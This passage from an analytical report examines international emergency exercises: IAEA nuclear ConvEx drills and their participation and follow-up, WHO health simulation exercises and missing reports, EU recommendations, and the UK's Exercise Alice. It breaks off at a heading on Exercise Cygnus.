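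## The IAEA: nuclear emergency exercises under the notification and assistance conventions

The nuclear emergency system gets far more everyday use than oil sharing ever did. The IAEA's *Nuclear Safety Review 2025* reports that in 2024 the agency learned of 178 events that involved, or might have involved, nuclear or radiological facilities and activities. National authorities reported some of them, and the agency learned of others from earthquake alerts and the press. Governments exchange messages about such events on USIE, a secure website open only to official users. Parts of the system are therefore always running, so some faults can be found without an exercise.

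Severe accidents are much rarer and require much more from the system. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, 230 IAEA staff worked around the clock for 54 days, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening Global Responses to Nuclear and Radiological Emergencies*. The agency uses exercises to prepare for emergencies of that size.

### Three levels of exercise

The agency's Convention Exercises, or ConvEx, take their name from the two 1986 conventions and come in three levels. ConvEx-1 is a communication check in which the IAEA sends an alert to contact points, and each must respond within a set time. According to the IAEA's *Preparing to Assist in a Nuclear or Radiological Emergency Under all Circumstances* (2020), staff also use these checks to confirm the registered contact details.

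Each ConvEx-2 exercise rehearses one part of the system, identified by a letter. In a ConvEx-2b, some states pretend to need help, and others decide what they could offer. The IAEA passes on the requests and works out an assistance plan with both sides, who then sign it. In a ConvEx-2e, participants practise judging the state of a damaged reactor and predicting what will happen next. In a ConvEx-2f, international organisations coordinate what they would tell the public.

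ConvEx-3 is the full-scale exercise. It builds on a national exercise in a host country, which plays the state where the accident happens. Other countries respond from their own emergency centres, and a few send teams. The last three ConvEx-3 exercises each ran for 36 hours.

The IAEA has been running more exercises. It ran two ConvEx-1 and four ConvEx-2 exercises in 2023, according to *Nuclear and Radiation Safety* (2024), the Director General's annual report to the General Conference of member states. The next edition, *Nuclear and Radiation Safety* (2025), lists thirteen exercises of all levels between July 2024 and June 2025. Pakistan, Chile, South Korea, Malawi, the United States and Slovenia each hosted a ConvEx-2 in that period, so hosting is not limited to countries with large nuclear industries.

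Countries always know about a ConvEx-3 exercise in advance. For the one on 24 and 25 June 2025, they had to register by 8 March. It is less clear how much warning they get at the lower levels. The IAEA shares the schedules for all three levels in advance because it wants more countries to take part, and its public descriptions of the levels from 2020 and 2025 do not call any of them unannounced. A schedule could still leave out the day or the hour, which would preserve most of the value of a ConvEx-1.

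### Participation has levelled off

The IAEA's *Strengthening Global Nuclear Emergency Preparedness* lists the host of every ConvEx-3 but gives no turnout figures for the first three, so the comparison begins in 2017.

| Year | Host | States taking part | International organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Romania | Not given | Not given |
| 2008 | Mexico | Not given | Not given |
| 2013 | Morocco | Not given | Not given |
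| 2017 | Hungary | 82 | 10 or 11 |
| 2021 | United Arab Emirates | 77 | 12 |
| 2025 | Romania | 76 | 10 |

The 2017 figures come from the IAEA's *Large-scale International Exercise Evaluating Response to a Nuclear Emergency Concludes* (2017), which gives the number of organisations as ten in the text and eleven in a photo caption. The next pair of figures comes from the IAEA (2021). For 2025, the agency announced "more than 75 countries", and the exact number appears in the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* (2026), delivered to the IAEA's Board of Governors. The agency calls the 2025 exercise its seventh ConvEx-3 but lists only six hosts. It may be counting an earlier international exercise, JINEX-1, but it does not explain the number.

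The Early Notification Convention had 135 parties in mid-2025. If all 76 participating states were parties, about 56 percent of the parties took part. The share may be lower, because the agency counts its member states, which don't have to be parties to the convention.

For a rough comparison with an earlier period, 55 states took part in JINEX-1 when the convention had 83 parties, according to the IAEA's *Report of the First Meeting of the Competent Authorities* (2001). That is about 66 percent on the same assumption. (A competent authority is the national body a government designates to deal with the IAEA under the conventions.) By 2025, the convention had gained 52 parties and the big exercise had gained 21 participants.

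This record looks more like a plateau than a decline. The count has dropped by six since 2017, but three exercises are too few to establish a trend, and the middle one took place during a pandemic. The share may have fallen partly because newer parties without reactors see little reason to staff an emergency centre for 36 hours. The IAEA has kept to its timetable of one ConvEx-3 every three to five years since 2005. In March 2020, with much of the world in lockdown, it still planned to hold the next exercise in 2021, and it did so.

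Interest in the system has grown in other ways. In 2001, 66 states sent people to the first meeting of competent authorities, including eight that had joined neither convention. By the twelfth meeting, in June 2024, 113 countries attended, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening Global Cooperation on Nuclear Emergency Preparedness*. More than 124 member states took part in at least one of the smaller exercises of 2023. Governments seem willing to send delegates to Vienna or answer a test message, but many do not take part in the 36-hour exercise.

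Officials have been asking for more participation in the exercises for years. The 2012 meeting of competent authorities called for it, according to an account posted by Kearney (2012). The 2020 meeting again stressed the importance of taking part, and in 2024 the head of the agency's emergency centre urged all members to join the upcoming ConvEx-3 exercise. Participation may have risen between 2012 and 2017 but has not risen since.

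### How much taking part involves

The IAEA's totals for ConvEx-3 do not distinguish a country that runs its crisis centre all night from one that sends a few messages. The ConvEx-2c of October 2023, built around a Romanian national exercise, shows how much the level of effort can vary. The IAEA's *International Exercise Builds Resilience for Emergency Preparedness* gives a total of 62 countries and international organisations, but only 30 countries activated their emergency response centres. Eight countries sent field teams to measure radiation from vehicles and aircraft.

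Australia took a substantial part in the 2017 exercise. According to the *2016–17 Annual Report* of ARPANSA, the country's radiation safety regulator, about 35 of the regulator's staff in Sydney and Melbourne worked in shifts through the 36 hours. The foreign affairs and health ministries and the Attorney-General's Department also took part. ARPANSA used the exercise to test a plan it had recently revised. Its staff modelled the spread of the release, advised on Australians abroad and helped write talking points for leaders, although the report does not mention any leader taking part.

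This is one country's account of its own performance. But if a government as far from Hungary as Australia's put that much into the exercise, it would be wrong to assume that the other 81 only signed up.

### Contact points that do not confirm

The only hard measure of performance in the IAEA's recent public reports comes from the communication checks. The share of emergency contact points that confirmed a test message fell from 51 percent in 2023 to 42 percent in 2024. The IAEA said it was working with contact points to keep the channels effective. On the same page of the review, it described participation in ConvEx-1 and ConvEx-2 as high for most exercises. Both statements can be true, because a country may take part in an exercise and still fail to confirm a message properly.

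An emergency call might still reach the contact points outside the 42 percent. The review says contact points confirm through the USIE website "and through other communication channels such as email and fax". If they had to confirm through more than one channel, an office that answered at once on the website but had its fax machine switched off would count as a failure. Some offices may also have read the message and not bothered to confirm a test. But if they knew roughly when the message was coming, they had time to prepare, and the low rate is more worrying than it would be after a surprise check.

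Two years of data are too few to establish a trend. The Director General's reports for 2024 and 2025 describe the exercises at length but give no response rates, so they cannot show whether 2023 was typical. The 2025 report states only that the agency evaluates its regular communication tests and shares the analysis. However, the IAEA did publish the unflattering figure in a document prepared for the same General Conference, which suggests that it was not concerned only with appearances.

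Delegates at the 2001 meeting were already concerned about the test results of some contact points, and they found several errors in the distributed list. As top priorities, they asked the agency to request updates at least twice a year and to report on the success of every communication test. Contact details go out of date however often someone corrects them, so the recurrence does not prove that nobody acted. Another cause may be that some offices lack the staff to read messages, which better software would not fix. In a 2024 IAEA analysis of countries' assessments of their own preparations, staffing for response organisations was one of the two requirements met least well.

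### The host writes the accident

In a ConvEx-3, the host country provides the plant and much of the scenario. The Paks nuclear power plant and the Hungarian regulator developed the 2017 scenario, according to PreventionWeb's *IAEA and Hungary to conduct international exercise to test global response*. The IAEA (2025) said on the eve of the 2025 exercise that the operator of Romania's Cernavodă plant and the Romanian regulator had developed that year's scenario. A committee of international organisations coordinated the part that crossed borders.

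There are good practical reasons for the host country to design the exercise. The plant's engineers can invent reactor readings that stay consistent from hour to hour, and the host's emergency services have to practise anyway. The 2023 exercise in Romania took eleven months to organise and involved more than 1,000 responders and other workers, and few governments would let outsiders design something on that scale. But the arrangement also gives an operator and its regulator a say in which of their weaknesses the world will see, though nothing suggests that the Hungarian or Romanian planners abused this.

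The last three scenarios all involved a power plant accident with a large release of radioactive material. PreventionWeb reported that the 2017 accident began with a loss of coolant, and ARPANSA called the release "Fukushima-like". The IAEA's lists of the issues participants had to deal with in 2017 and 2021 are almost identical in wording, from information exchange to trade in goods. It is sensible to rehearse a large release from a power plant, because that is the kind of accident governments wrote the conventions for. The 2013 exercise presumably involved another kind of emergency, since Morocco, the host, had no nuclear power plant at the time.

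The host of a ConvEx-3 exercise agrees to play the accident state long before the simulated accident, so the exercise leaves out the decision to tell anyone, which may be the hardest part of a real one. Under the Early Notification Convention, governments judge for themselves whether an event is an accident they must report, as delegates noted in 2001. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly about Chernobyl until Swedish monitors had detected the fallout. The exercise can show how quickly a willing government notifies others, but not how neighbours would cope if a government kept an accident secret. An organiser could delay the notification to see who starts asking questions, but a government would have to agree to play the one hiding the accident.

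The Assistance Convention has a similar gap, because countries that volunteer for an exercise will seldom refuse to help in it. Parties are supposed to tell the IAEA which experts and equipment they could make available, within the limits of their capabilities. By the end of 2024, 43 of the convention's 129 parties had registered capabilities in the agency's assistance network, up from 35 in early 2020. Some of the others may have nothing to offer, and exercises among the registered parties provide little evidence about them.

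Registration also makes the countries with the least reliable contact points the least likely to be tested. The IAEA invited countries to register for the 2025 exercise through their official contact points on USIE. A country whose contact point no longer works might never see the invitation, and its absence would look like a decision not to take part.

A 36-hour exercise is also too short to reveal problems such as exhausted specialists and competing demands for the same equipment. It does make people hand over between shifts, unlike an office-hours drill, but the agency's response to Fukushima lasted 54 days.

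### Familiar ground

Repeated exercises in one place can make the job easier than it would be in an emergency. Field teams from Bulgaria, Canada, France, Israel, Lithuania, Moldova, Sweden and the United States practised radiation monitoring at Cernavodă as part of the 2025 exercise. All of these countries except Canada and Sweden had also sent teams to Romania for the October 2023 exercise, where they surveyed a simulated release from the same plant. Teams from those six countries presumably knew some of the roads and some of their Romanian colleagues by 2025.

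That is good for training, and those teams would be the right ones to call in a real accident at Cernavodă. But it makes the exercise a weaker test than it looks of whether the assistance network can get strangers working together in an unfamiliar country. Petre Min, who ran emergency preparedness at the Romanian regulator, said after the 2023 exercise that the hardest part was keeping players to the agreed procedures, "with little room for improvisation". An exercise with over 1,000 people and several foreign teams needs that discipline. But people often improvise because a procedure does not fit the situation, so organisers who suppress improvisation may miss the problems they were looking for.

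In 2001, some delegates doubted that regional teams could help after a large accident, because neighbouring countries would need all their people at home. The 2025 team list includes two such neighbours, Bulgaria and Moldova, which were coordinating protection for their own populations while also sending experts to Romania. An exercise report that stated whether they had enough people for both would help answer the delegates' question.

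### New difficulties, and an exercise in lockdown

Although the exercises repeat, organisers have kept adding difficulties. In 2021, a ConvEx-3 included an international assistance mission for the first time. Experts from France, South Korea and the United States joined IAEA staff in measuring radiation around the plant in the United Arab Emirates, and 111 laboratories around the world analysed the results. This tested real instruments and data links. The agency also simulated social media throughout the exercise, so press officers had to deal with public responses to their statements.

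The 2025 exercise went further by including threats to the plant's computers and physical security, according to the IAEA's *Global Nuclear Emergency Exercise Concludes, Testing International Response in Simulated Reactor Accident* (2025). This brings security officials, who tend to guard information, into an exercise that depends on sharing it. Romania's neighbours also had to align measures such as evacuation zones and the distribution of iodine tablets. That can be politically awkward, since people on one side of a border will want to know why those on the other side are leaving. These changes are some evidence that the programme has not become a ceremony, although they still rest on the assumption that every government involved wants to cooperate.

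The best evidence that the exercises are still working well comes from a smaller one, a three-day ConvEx-2b due to begin on 24 March 2020, just as the pandemic was closing offices across the world. The IAEA went ahead, and 35 countries took part, 17 asking for help and 18 offering it. Many responders worked from home. Participants also adapted their plans to the pandemic by arranging for assistance teams to take a COVID-19 test on arrival and receive protective equipment. The agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, chaired a briefing in the middle of the exercise.

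The organisers had not planned for the pandemic, so for once the participants faced an unscripted complication. The IEA, by contrast, postponed its 2020 exercise, even though part of it runs by email.

The agency tests itself as well as its members. Its staff rehearse a full response every three months, in eight-hour exercises involving 35 to 40 people. In May 2024 they ran one from a backup centre outside Vienna to check that they could work if they lost their main one.

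### Where the findings go

After the 2017 and 2021 exercises, the IAEA promised to compile participants' feedback into a report on good practices and areas for improvement, but did not say whether the report would be public. For the March 2020 exercise, it said it would post the results and its evaluation on USIE, where governments and international organisations could learn from them. States have reasons to prefer this arrangement, and it is better than each country keeping its lessons to itself, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether anyone corrected the faults.

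National accounts fill little of the gap. ARPANSA called the 2017 exercise "invaluable" for examining its plans and identifying possible improvements, but didn't name any. The IAEA's public announcements about the last three ConvEx-3 exercises don't mention any recommendation from an earlier exercise either. The restricted reports may well go through the findings of earlier reports one by one, but nobody without access can tell.

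The effects of the competent authorities' meetings are easier to trace. In 2001, delegates wanted contact points to reply to a ConvEx-1 immediately, and the exercise now has a set response time. They asked for a meeting every two years and got it. They also wanted a more systematic exercise programme with regular small exercises, which is roughly what the IAEA now runs. But many states wanted large exercises every three years, rather than every two as the agency had suggested, because of the burden at home, and since 2013 the interval has been four years.

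Even a simple improvement can take years. The 2020 meeting encouraged the IAEA to make a version of USIE that works well on mobile phones, which would help duty officers who receive alerts at night. By July 2025, the agency had built the mobile design and planned to launch the new website in 2026.

The annex to the Director General's annual report is a table that matches the General Conference's requests with the paragraphs describing the agency's response. The table makes it easy to see whether the agency acted on a request, but not whether the action worked. Under the request for exercises, for example, a reader finds how many took place, where, and on what subject. Similarly, the paragraphs on the June 2024 competent authorities' meeting list activities that address its conclusions, including the field teams' practice at Cernavodă, but don't list the conclusions themselves or show which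 remain open. This is what one would expect from Meyer and Rowan's theory, although a list of activities is also the easiest thing for an official to compile.

The IAEA planned a more ambitious follow-up to the 2025 exercise, with a technical meeting to analyse the outcomes and a final report to guide preparations for an international conference on nuclear emergencies in Riyadh at the end of the year. More than 450 participants from over 100 countries attended the conference, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Nuclear emergency summit opens in Riyadh*. It is unclear whether the report was ready in time or whether anyone outside the official network has seen it. In March 2026, the European Union welcomed the exercise's "successful implementation" and praised its new elements, but did not mention a report or any fault the exercise had found.

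The competent authorities meet every two years, and their first meeting since the exercise was due in 2026. The delegates were the obvious people to review the 2025 findings and assign someone to fix each fault, but it is also unclear whether they did. They could have asked whether the share of contact points confirming test messages had recovered from 42 percent, which they could learn from the results of any later communication check.

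## The WHO: voluntary health exercises and missing reports

The IEA and the IAEA mostly rehearse systems that their own staff help to run, whereas most WHO exercises take place inside one country and are led by its health ministry with WHO's help. The WHO programme has grown quickly. WHO supported 117 exercises from 2016 to 2019, and *Building resilient health systems through simulation exercises to strengthen emergency preparedness* (Mayigane, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) puts the total since 2016 at more than 331. Much less is known about what the exercises found, and even less about what anyone did afterwards.

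### One compulsory form and three voluntary checks

Under the International Health Regulations, every state must report each year, based on its own assessment, whether it has the capacities the rules require, such as laboratories and disease surveillance. In 2015, during the Ebola epidemic that killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa, a committee reviewing the regulations recommended that countries stop relying on self-assessment alone. WHO responded by adding three voluntary instruments. In an external evaluation, visiting experts and national officials score a country's capacities together. In an after-action review, people who responded to a real outbreak or disaster review what went well and badly. The third instrument is the simulation exercise.

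The annual form and the external evaluation mostly record whether a country has things such as an emergency plan, while a review or an exercise can show whether the plan works. Only the annual form is compulsory. In it, a government assesses itself, and it is less likely than a review or an exercise to reveal that a plan fails in practice.

Voluntary checks can still become common. By August 2026, 130 of WHO's 194 member states had undergone at least one external evaluation, and Papua New Guinea's that month was the 196th overall, according to WHO's *Many hands, one goal* (2026).

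### The government owns the report

WHO's guidance for countries, *After Action Reviews and Simulation Exercises under the International Health Regulations 2005* (2018), sets the rules on releasing results. A government decides whether to hold an exercise and sets its purpose and scope. A team of national experts, with foreign ones if the government wants them, runs the exercise and drafts the findings, which the government then reviews and finalises. The full report goes to the people involved for comment and then to the health ministry or a similar body for endorsement. WHO encourages governments to publish it, but they can refuse.

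For an exercise to count towards the monitoring of the regulations, the ministry must send WHO a shorter account on a standard form within four weeks, and WHO posts the information online. The form covers the scenario, the capacities tested, performance ratings and the main recommendations, and has a yes/no box for whether the full report will be public. A government can still hold an exercise without submitting the form, but the exercise will not count.

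Even if every ministry complied, the forms would not show whether anyone had corrected a fault. They have no question about what happened to the previous exercise's recommendations, and the action plan is a separate template that ministries don't have to submit. Participants grade each objective as soon as the exercise is over, on a four-step scale from "performed without challenges" to "unable to be performed". They may grade leniently because they have just spent two days working together.

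WHO asks political leaders not to use exercises "for accountability purposes", so that participants look for weaknesses in the system without fear of blame. It also asks governments to share results, on the grounds that this builds mutual accountability between states. These two requests are hard to reconcile. A country can be held to account without blaming individual officials, but that may not reassure a minister. WHO acknowledges that some governments have been reluctant to share. Stoto, Nelson and colleagues (2019), in *Getting the most from after action reviews to improve global health security*, list reasons for holding back from such reviews, including legal liability, political reactions and national security.

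But the WHO also offers governments an incentive to publish their weaknesses, since doing so can attract money from donors. This is a useful exception to Meyer and Rowan's theory that organisations win support by looking competent. The incentive probably works best for faults that money can fix, such as a shortage of laboratory equipment, and less well for a quarrel between two ministries.

### More than half of the exercise reports were unavailable

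In *Simulation exercises and after action reviews*, Copper, Mayigane and colleagues (2020) tried to collect every report from the exercises and reviews that WHO supported between February 2016 and December 2019. They obtained 56 reports for the 117 exercises and 42 for the 63 reviews.

| | Exercises | After-action reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by WHO | 117 | 63 |
| Reports available to the researchers | 56 (47.9%) | 42 (66.7%) |
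| African Region | 32 | 32 |
| European Region | 12 | 5 |
| Eastern Mediterranean Region | 8 | 3 |
| Western Pacific Region | 6 | 2 |
| South-East Asia Region | 2 | 0 |
| Region of the Americas | 1 | 0 |

The regional figures for exercises add up to 61 because one global exercise, with 33 countries, counts once in each of the six regions.

A report counted as "available" if the government had sent it to WHO and the researchers could obtain it. The researchers all worked at WHO headquarters, and some of the reports they read may never have been public, so the 47.9 percent is not a publication rate. It also isn't the share of exercises that produced a report, since a ministry could have written one and not sent it to WHO. Copper and colleagues suspected that governments were classifying reports on security-sensitive scenarios, such as nuclear or chemical emergencies.

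Officials can learn from an exercise even if nobody sends WHO a report. Two officials who discover during one that each expected the other to close the airport can agree afterwards which of them will do it. But WHO cannot follow up a recommendation it has never seen, and an official who takes over one of those jobs three years later may not know what was agreed.

WHO's own count of the reports also seems unsettled. WHO's *Simulation Exercise & After-Action Review Analysis Shows Need to Increase Awareness* (2019) describes an analysis of 52 exercise reports submitted up to January 2019. The later study includes only 44, from exercises held in 2016, 2017 and 2018. The two analyses may have used different definitions, but an outsider would struggle to tell how many reports exist.

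The regional split doesn't reliably show where exercises happen. African countries have more outbreaks, receive more foreign funding for this work and ask WHO for help more often. Countries in the Americas may run exercises without WHO and have no reason to report them. Some exercises in every region will have had other sponsors.

### What the exercises tested, and what real emergencies tested

Of the 56 exercises, 36 included a tabletop discussion, ten were functional, ten were full-scale and only two included a drill. These add up to 58 because two exercises combined two types. *After-action reviews and simulations exercises within the monitoring and evaluation framework* (Pei, Charles and colleagues, 2019) covered 17 exercise reports from 2018, 15 of them on tabletops.

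WHO advises countries to begin with tabletop exercises and work up to harder ones, so a new programme should contain many tabletops. Countries might also choose tabletops because they need fewer resources than any other kind of exercise. Copper and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right. A chronological record of each country's exercises would help, because a country following WHO's advice should have moved on from tabletops after a few years.

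The study also coded which of the 13 capacities in the regulations each exercise or review had covered.

| Capacity | Exercises (of 56) | Reviews (of 42) |
|---|---|---|
| National health emergency framework | 51 or 56 | 39 |
| Risk communication | 48 | 39 |
| Coordination and national contact point | 45 | Not given |
| Surveillance | 31 | 37 |
| Health services | 29 | 41 |
| Laboratories | 24 | 35 |
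| Food safety | 4 | 0 |
| Chemical events | 2 | 0 |
| Radiation emergencies | 1 | 0 |

The first row is uncertain because the paper gives both 56 exercises and 91.1 percent, and 91.1 percent of 56 is 51.

Nearly every review of a real emergency examined health services, meaning the treatment and isolation of patients, but only about half of the exercises did. Officials can talk through who is in charge and what to tell the press, but a discussion is a poor way to check whether a clinic has supplies such as gloves. A programme made up mostly of tabletop exercises will therefore tend to examine coordination repeatedly and treatment less often. Copper and colleagues list inadequate infection control and too little isolation of patients among the main problems in the reports, and both recurred in the COVID-19 pandemic.

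This comparison has limits because WHO tells organisers to choose a few objectives, so no single exercise should cover everything. Exercises also covered the three hazards in the last rows of the table, which none of the available reviews did. Outbreaks still made up 46 of the 56 scenarios. The most common was an invented disease (ten exercises), followed by cholera (nine) and Ebola (eight). Health ministries run these exercises and mostly deal with outbreaks.

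The reports give some reason to think that the exercises were finding faults. All 17 exercise reports from 2018 that Pei and colleagues read listed gaps, while only six listed strengths. A programme held for show would more likely produce the reverse. The most common gap, in five reports, was that people did not understand their roles in an emergency. Four reports described trouble with coordination, and four described participants who were unfamiliar with their own procedures.

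The recommendations were weaker. The most common ones for the emergency framework included holding regular training and exercises, writing plans and procedures, and defining roles. Copper and colleagues warned that advice to train people or develop plans is hard to act on unless it is concrete. Birkland's theory predicts vague recommendations like these, although defining roles is a reasonable recommendation when officials don't know who is responsible for what.

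### 357 European recommendations

The European Commission's health exercises provide a longer record, with no missing reports. The Commission organised 17 exercises between 2005 and 2018 and two reviews during the 2009 influenza pandemic. Twelve of the exercises were discussions and five were command-post exercises, in which participants respond from their usual emergency centres. The 19 reports contain 357 recommendations, with between 5 and 55 in each.

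Researchers later sorted the recommendations by who was supposed to act. Of these, 211 (59 percent) were for European Union bodies, 64 for countries and 57 for both. The remaining 25 had no clear addressee. They also matched each recommendation to a capacity in the Health Regulations. Coordination accounted for 26 percent, and emergency management and risk communication for 10 percent each. Less than 1 percent concerned food safety and none concerned radiation, although two of the scenarios were radiological.

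The recommendations often described a tool or role that existed on paper but that people used wrongly or had not heard of. A country would count such a tool as present on its annual form, so the recommendations added information that the countries' own scores missed. They did not concentrate on the areas in which countries had given themselves low scores.

The same subjects came up repeatedly. Thirty-four recommendations dealt with exchanging information, and another 27 with the EU's early warning system for health threats. Thirty-four were for common procedures. Thirty-three were for clearer roles, and 29 of these concerned the roles of EU bodies, most often the Commission.

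In 2021 the Commission published ten early lessons from COVID-19, eight of which resembled recommendations from the earlier exercises and reviews. One lesson was that international surveillance and alerts had been too weak. A 2005 exercise called Common Ground had already recommended a system for entering data online in real time during a crisis, and similar advice followed in 2009, 2013, 2017 and 2018. Staff shortages, the joint purchase of medical supplies and false information about vaccines had also come up before.

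This is good evidence that the exercises found real weaknesses, but it is less conclusive about whether anyone ignored them. Among 357 recommendations, many of them general, some will resemble the lessons of almost any health crisis, and every crisis produces complaints about information sharing. Europe's institutions and tools also changed a great deal over those 13 years, so a surveillance recommendation from 2018 may concern the same fault as the one from 2005, or a new fault in the system that officials built to fix it. The researchers worked from the exercise reports and had no separate records of implementation, so they could not say which recommendations the EU had carried out before the pandemic or whether doing so would have improved the response.

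The reports made follow-up difficult. Only six of the 19 named a body responsible for following up each recommendation, and none included or led to an action plan. The teams that wrote the reports had no authority to assign tasks. The Commission held no more exercises of this kind from 2019 to 2021.

COVID-19 sped up some of the changes. The EU created a new health emergency authority in 2021 and adopted a stronger law on cross-border health threats in 2022. Under that law, assessments of national preparedness must lead to action plans within nine months, but this deadline applies only to member states, while most of the old recommendations had been for EU bodies. This fits Meyer and Rowan's work, which suggested that an international body would be keener to evaluate its members than itself.

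### The search for a corrected fault

Pei and colleagues at WHO wrote in 2019 that all the reports contained clear recommendations but that nobody knew whether countries had carried them out. That December, WHO held a meeting in Tunis to find better ways to monitor and report on exercises and reviews. A year later, Copper and colleagues, also at WHO, called implementation a longstanding problem and said that a guide to it would appear soon.

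WHO has since put some of the responsibility on its own staff. Under the 2023 edition of its manual, WHO country offices must follow up the recommendations of national exercises and regularly report progress on the corrections to their regional office, which must document the outcomes. If the offices do this, WHO already has most of what it needs to calculate how many recommendations countries have closed. But Mayigane and colleagues, who work at WHO, wrote in 2026 that exercises often happen in isolation or without adequate follow-up.

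Individual countries provide more encouraging evidence. After an outbreak of pneumonic plague in Madagascar in 2017, a review identified 23 priority improvements, nine of which matched recommendations from an external evaluation in July that year. A year after the review, cases had fallen by about 90 percent, and Stoto and colleagues took this as a sign that the improvements had made an important difference. They may have, but a quieter year often follows an unusually bad outbreak whatever anyone does. The review also followed a real emergency, which gives a government stronger reasons to act than an exercise does.

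A health ministry official in Kiribati credited exercises with changes to national plans and information-sharing procedures, according to WHO's *Getting ready for the next pandemic* (2025). This is more specific than the usual praise, though a revised plan is untested until somebody tries to use it.

Mayigane and colleagues describe how Saudi Arabia regularly holds exercises before the annual Hajj pilgrimage. This avoids much of the problem that standby regimes have, because more than a million pilgrims arrive soon afterwards and test the arrangements. If organisers ignored a fault in crowd transport, it would soon become obvious.

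Ukraine comes closest to testing the same fault twice. In September 2024, during the war, several of its agencies held a tabletop exercise on a radiological emergency at a nuclear power plant. The exercise revealed bottlenecks in coordination and a need for more local drills. A journal published the findings in December 2025. Ukraine has since held a series of exercises on its response to radiological emergencies, according to WHO (2026). These would count as verified closure if they put the same agencies under the same strain and the bottlenecks had gone, but WHO's account of the series does not mention whether the bottlenecks remained.

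Satisfaction surveys are easier to find than results of this kind. After a 2023 training course and pandemic exercise in Morocco, 90 percent of the participants surveyed found the exercise valuable for planning, and 85 percent felt more confident about working with other sectors. Those are reasonable measures of training, but participants can rate an exercise highly even if it missed every serious fault in the plan.

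### Polaris and HorizonX

WHO has recently begun to run large multi-country exercises called Polaris. The first, on 3 and 4 April 2025, involved 17 countries, more than 20 organisations and networks, and over 300 people, according to Scott Dowell's slides introducing it. The second, on 22 and 23 April 2026, involved 26 countries and areas, 25 partner agencies and more than 600 experts, according to WHO's *Countries showcase global health emergency response and coordination capacities* (2026).

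Participation is therefore rising, though from a low level. Even the second exercise involved about one in eight of the 196 parties to the regulations, fewer countries than the 33 in the global exercise that Copper and colleagues counted. Participants did practical work as well as talking. Malaysia's team worked from its real crisis centre and dealt with simulated staff shortages, and Brunei tested disease surveillance at its airport. Partner organisations said in a survey what help they could provide, and organisers used the answers during the exercise to match offers with countries' needs.

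The scenario was an outbreak that had spread to 27 countries and that WHO had already declared an international emergency. The exercise therefore seems to have left out the decision to declare one, much as the IEA's early tests assumed that members had already agreed to act. The stated objectives of the first Polaris were also closer to training than to testing: to practise sharing information, to raise awareness of the experts and extra staff available to countries, and to encourage joint leadership. An exercise with those aims could not easily include a government that hides an outbreak or refuses to send its staff abroad.

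WHO's leaders announced good results quickly. In a WHO news release (2025) after the first exercise, the head of its emergencies programme called it a strong signal that countries were "collectively more ready than we were". His successor said the second showed "what it looks like when countries are prepared and ready to act together", in a statement reproduced by the Brazilian health institute Fiocruz before the after-action report on that exercise had appeared. Press releases are usually cheerful, and the report may be much more critical. In *The Region of the Americas continues to strengthen its pandemic response capacity*, PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas, promises recommendations for each country and region.

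WHO says the second Polaris exercise built on countries' recommendations from the first, as a good programme should. WHO's account does not list those recommendations, so readers cannot check which ones shaped the second exercise. It is unclear whether WHO has published a full report on either exercise.

WHO has published a report on a more awkward subject, which is who would get vaccines, antiviral drugs and tests in an influenza pandemic. *Simulation exercise for influenza A(H5N1) response on access, allocation, and deployment* presents the findings of a September 2025 exercise in which WHO brought governments, partner organisations and companies together to work through that scenario. Scenarios are also becoming more varied in at least one region. Western Pacific countries rehearsed a cross-border food safety emergency in September 2026, according to Kiripost's *Western Pacific Countries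 Test Response to Cross-Border Food Crisis*. Food safety was among the capacities that earlier exercises had tested least.

WHO now wants countries to replace occasional exercises with permanent national programmes, and in early 2026 it issued guidance on setting them up. Its own equivalent is HorizonX, a multi-year programme that includes Polaris. WHO first said HorizonX would focus on diseases that pass between animals and people, and would be guided by targets for how quickly countries detect, report and respond to outbreaks. It has since widened the programme to all hazards and plans to run it in cycles that progress from tabletop to functional to full-scale exercises.

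A cycle of exercises would let organisers check whether a fault found in a tabletop discussion was still there when people had to do the work. Response times would also be harder to embellish than participants' ratings, and WHO could compare them across exercises. WHO scheduled the global launch of HorizonX for 7 December 2026. In its announcement, *Global Launch of HorizonX* (2026), it acknowledges that a health system with plans and capacities is not always ready to act.

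## The United Kingdom: pandemic exercises whose recommendations were not carried out

National governments have to make most of the corrections after an international exercise, whichever agency organises it. WHO cannot hire nurses for a member state or rewrite its quarantine law, and outsiders rarely learn whether the government has made such changes. The United Kingdom is an exception because its public inquiry had legal power to demand documents and sworn testimony. *Module 1* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, draws on more than 18,000 documents and 68 witnesses. It traces the findings of two 2016 exercises through minutes, letters and progress reports until the pandemic arrived.

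The British record may not be typical, because governments hold inquiries after things go badly. Nobody has looked as closely at a country that corrected its faults and then had a milder emergency.

### Exercise Alice: a coronavirus outbreak

In 2015, South Korea quarantined about 17,000 people during an outbreak of MERS, a deadly coronavirus disease. England's Chief Medical Officer, Sally Davies, wanted to know how the health system would cope with a similar outbreak. In a letter to participants, which appears in the Welsh Government's *Annex 2* (2022), she announced a one-day tabletop exercise to be held in London on 15 February 2016.

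The scenario began with three patients in hospital and grew to 50 confirmed cases with about 650 possible contacts. Officials came from the health department, NHS England and Public Health England, the agency then responsible for infectious diseases. Scotland and Wales sent observers, but local government did not take part.

Participants asked how South Korea had managed its outbreak. They discussed whether to force exposed people into quarantine, perhaps in hotels, or ask them to isolate at home. The report listed 12 actions, including developing a diagnostic test with a plan to scale up capacity, writing a briefing paper on South Korea, and comparing the pros and cons of quarantine and self-isolation.

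Exercise Alice was well targeted. A senior official chose its subject out of worry about a real outbreak abroad, and participants discussed awkward questions about restricting people's movements. But Hallett found that the health department, which was supposed to assign the 12 actions, assigned none of them. The department's top official, Christopher Wormald, told the inquiry that some had been partly carried out. Nobody finished the paper on South Korea or the work on quarantine.

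Few people who had not taken part in Exercise Alice could have complained, because few of them knew about it. Public Health England at first refused to give details, citing national security, according to City AM's *Government ran secret coronavirus outbreak exercise five years ago*. Moosa Qureshi, an NHS doctor, had used freedom of information law to secure the report's release by October 2021, according to Leigh Day's *Coronavirus simulation report Exercise Alice among seven released after campaign* (2021). The Local Government Association, which represents councils, did not hear of Alice until autumn 2022.

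By then it was hard even to find out what had happened to the 12 actions. Public Health England had handed its health protection work to the new UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) in October 2021. When asked about each action, UKHSA (2023) confirmed that it held only part of the information.

### Exercise Cygnus: an influenza pandemic in its seventh week

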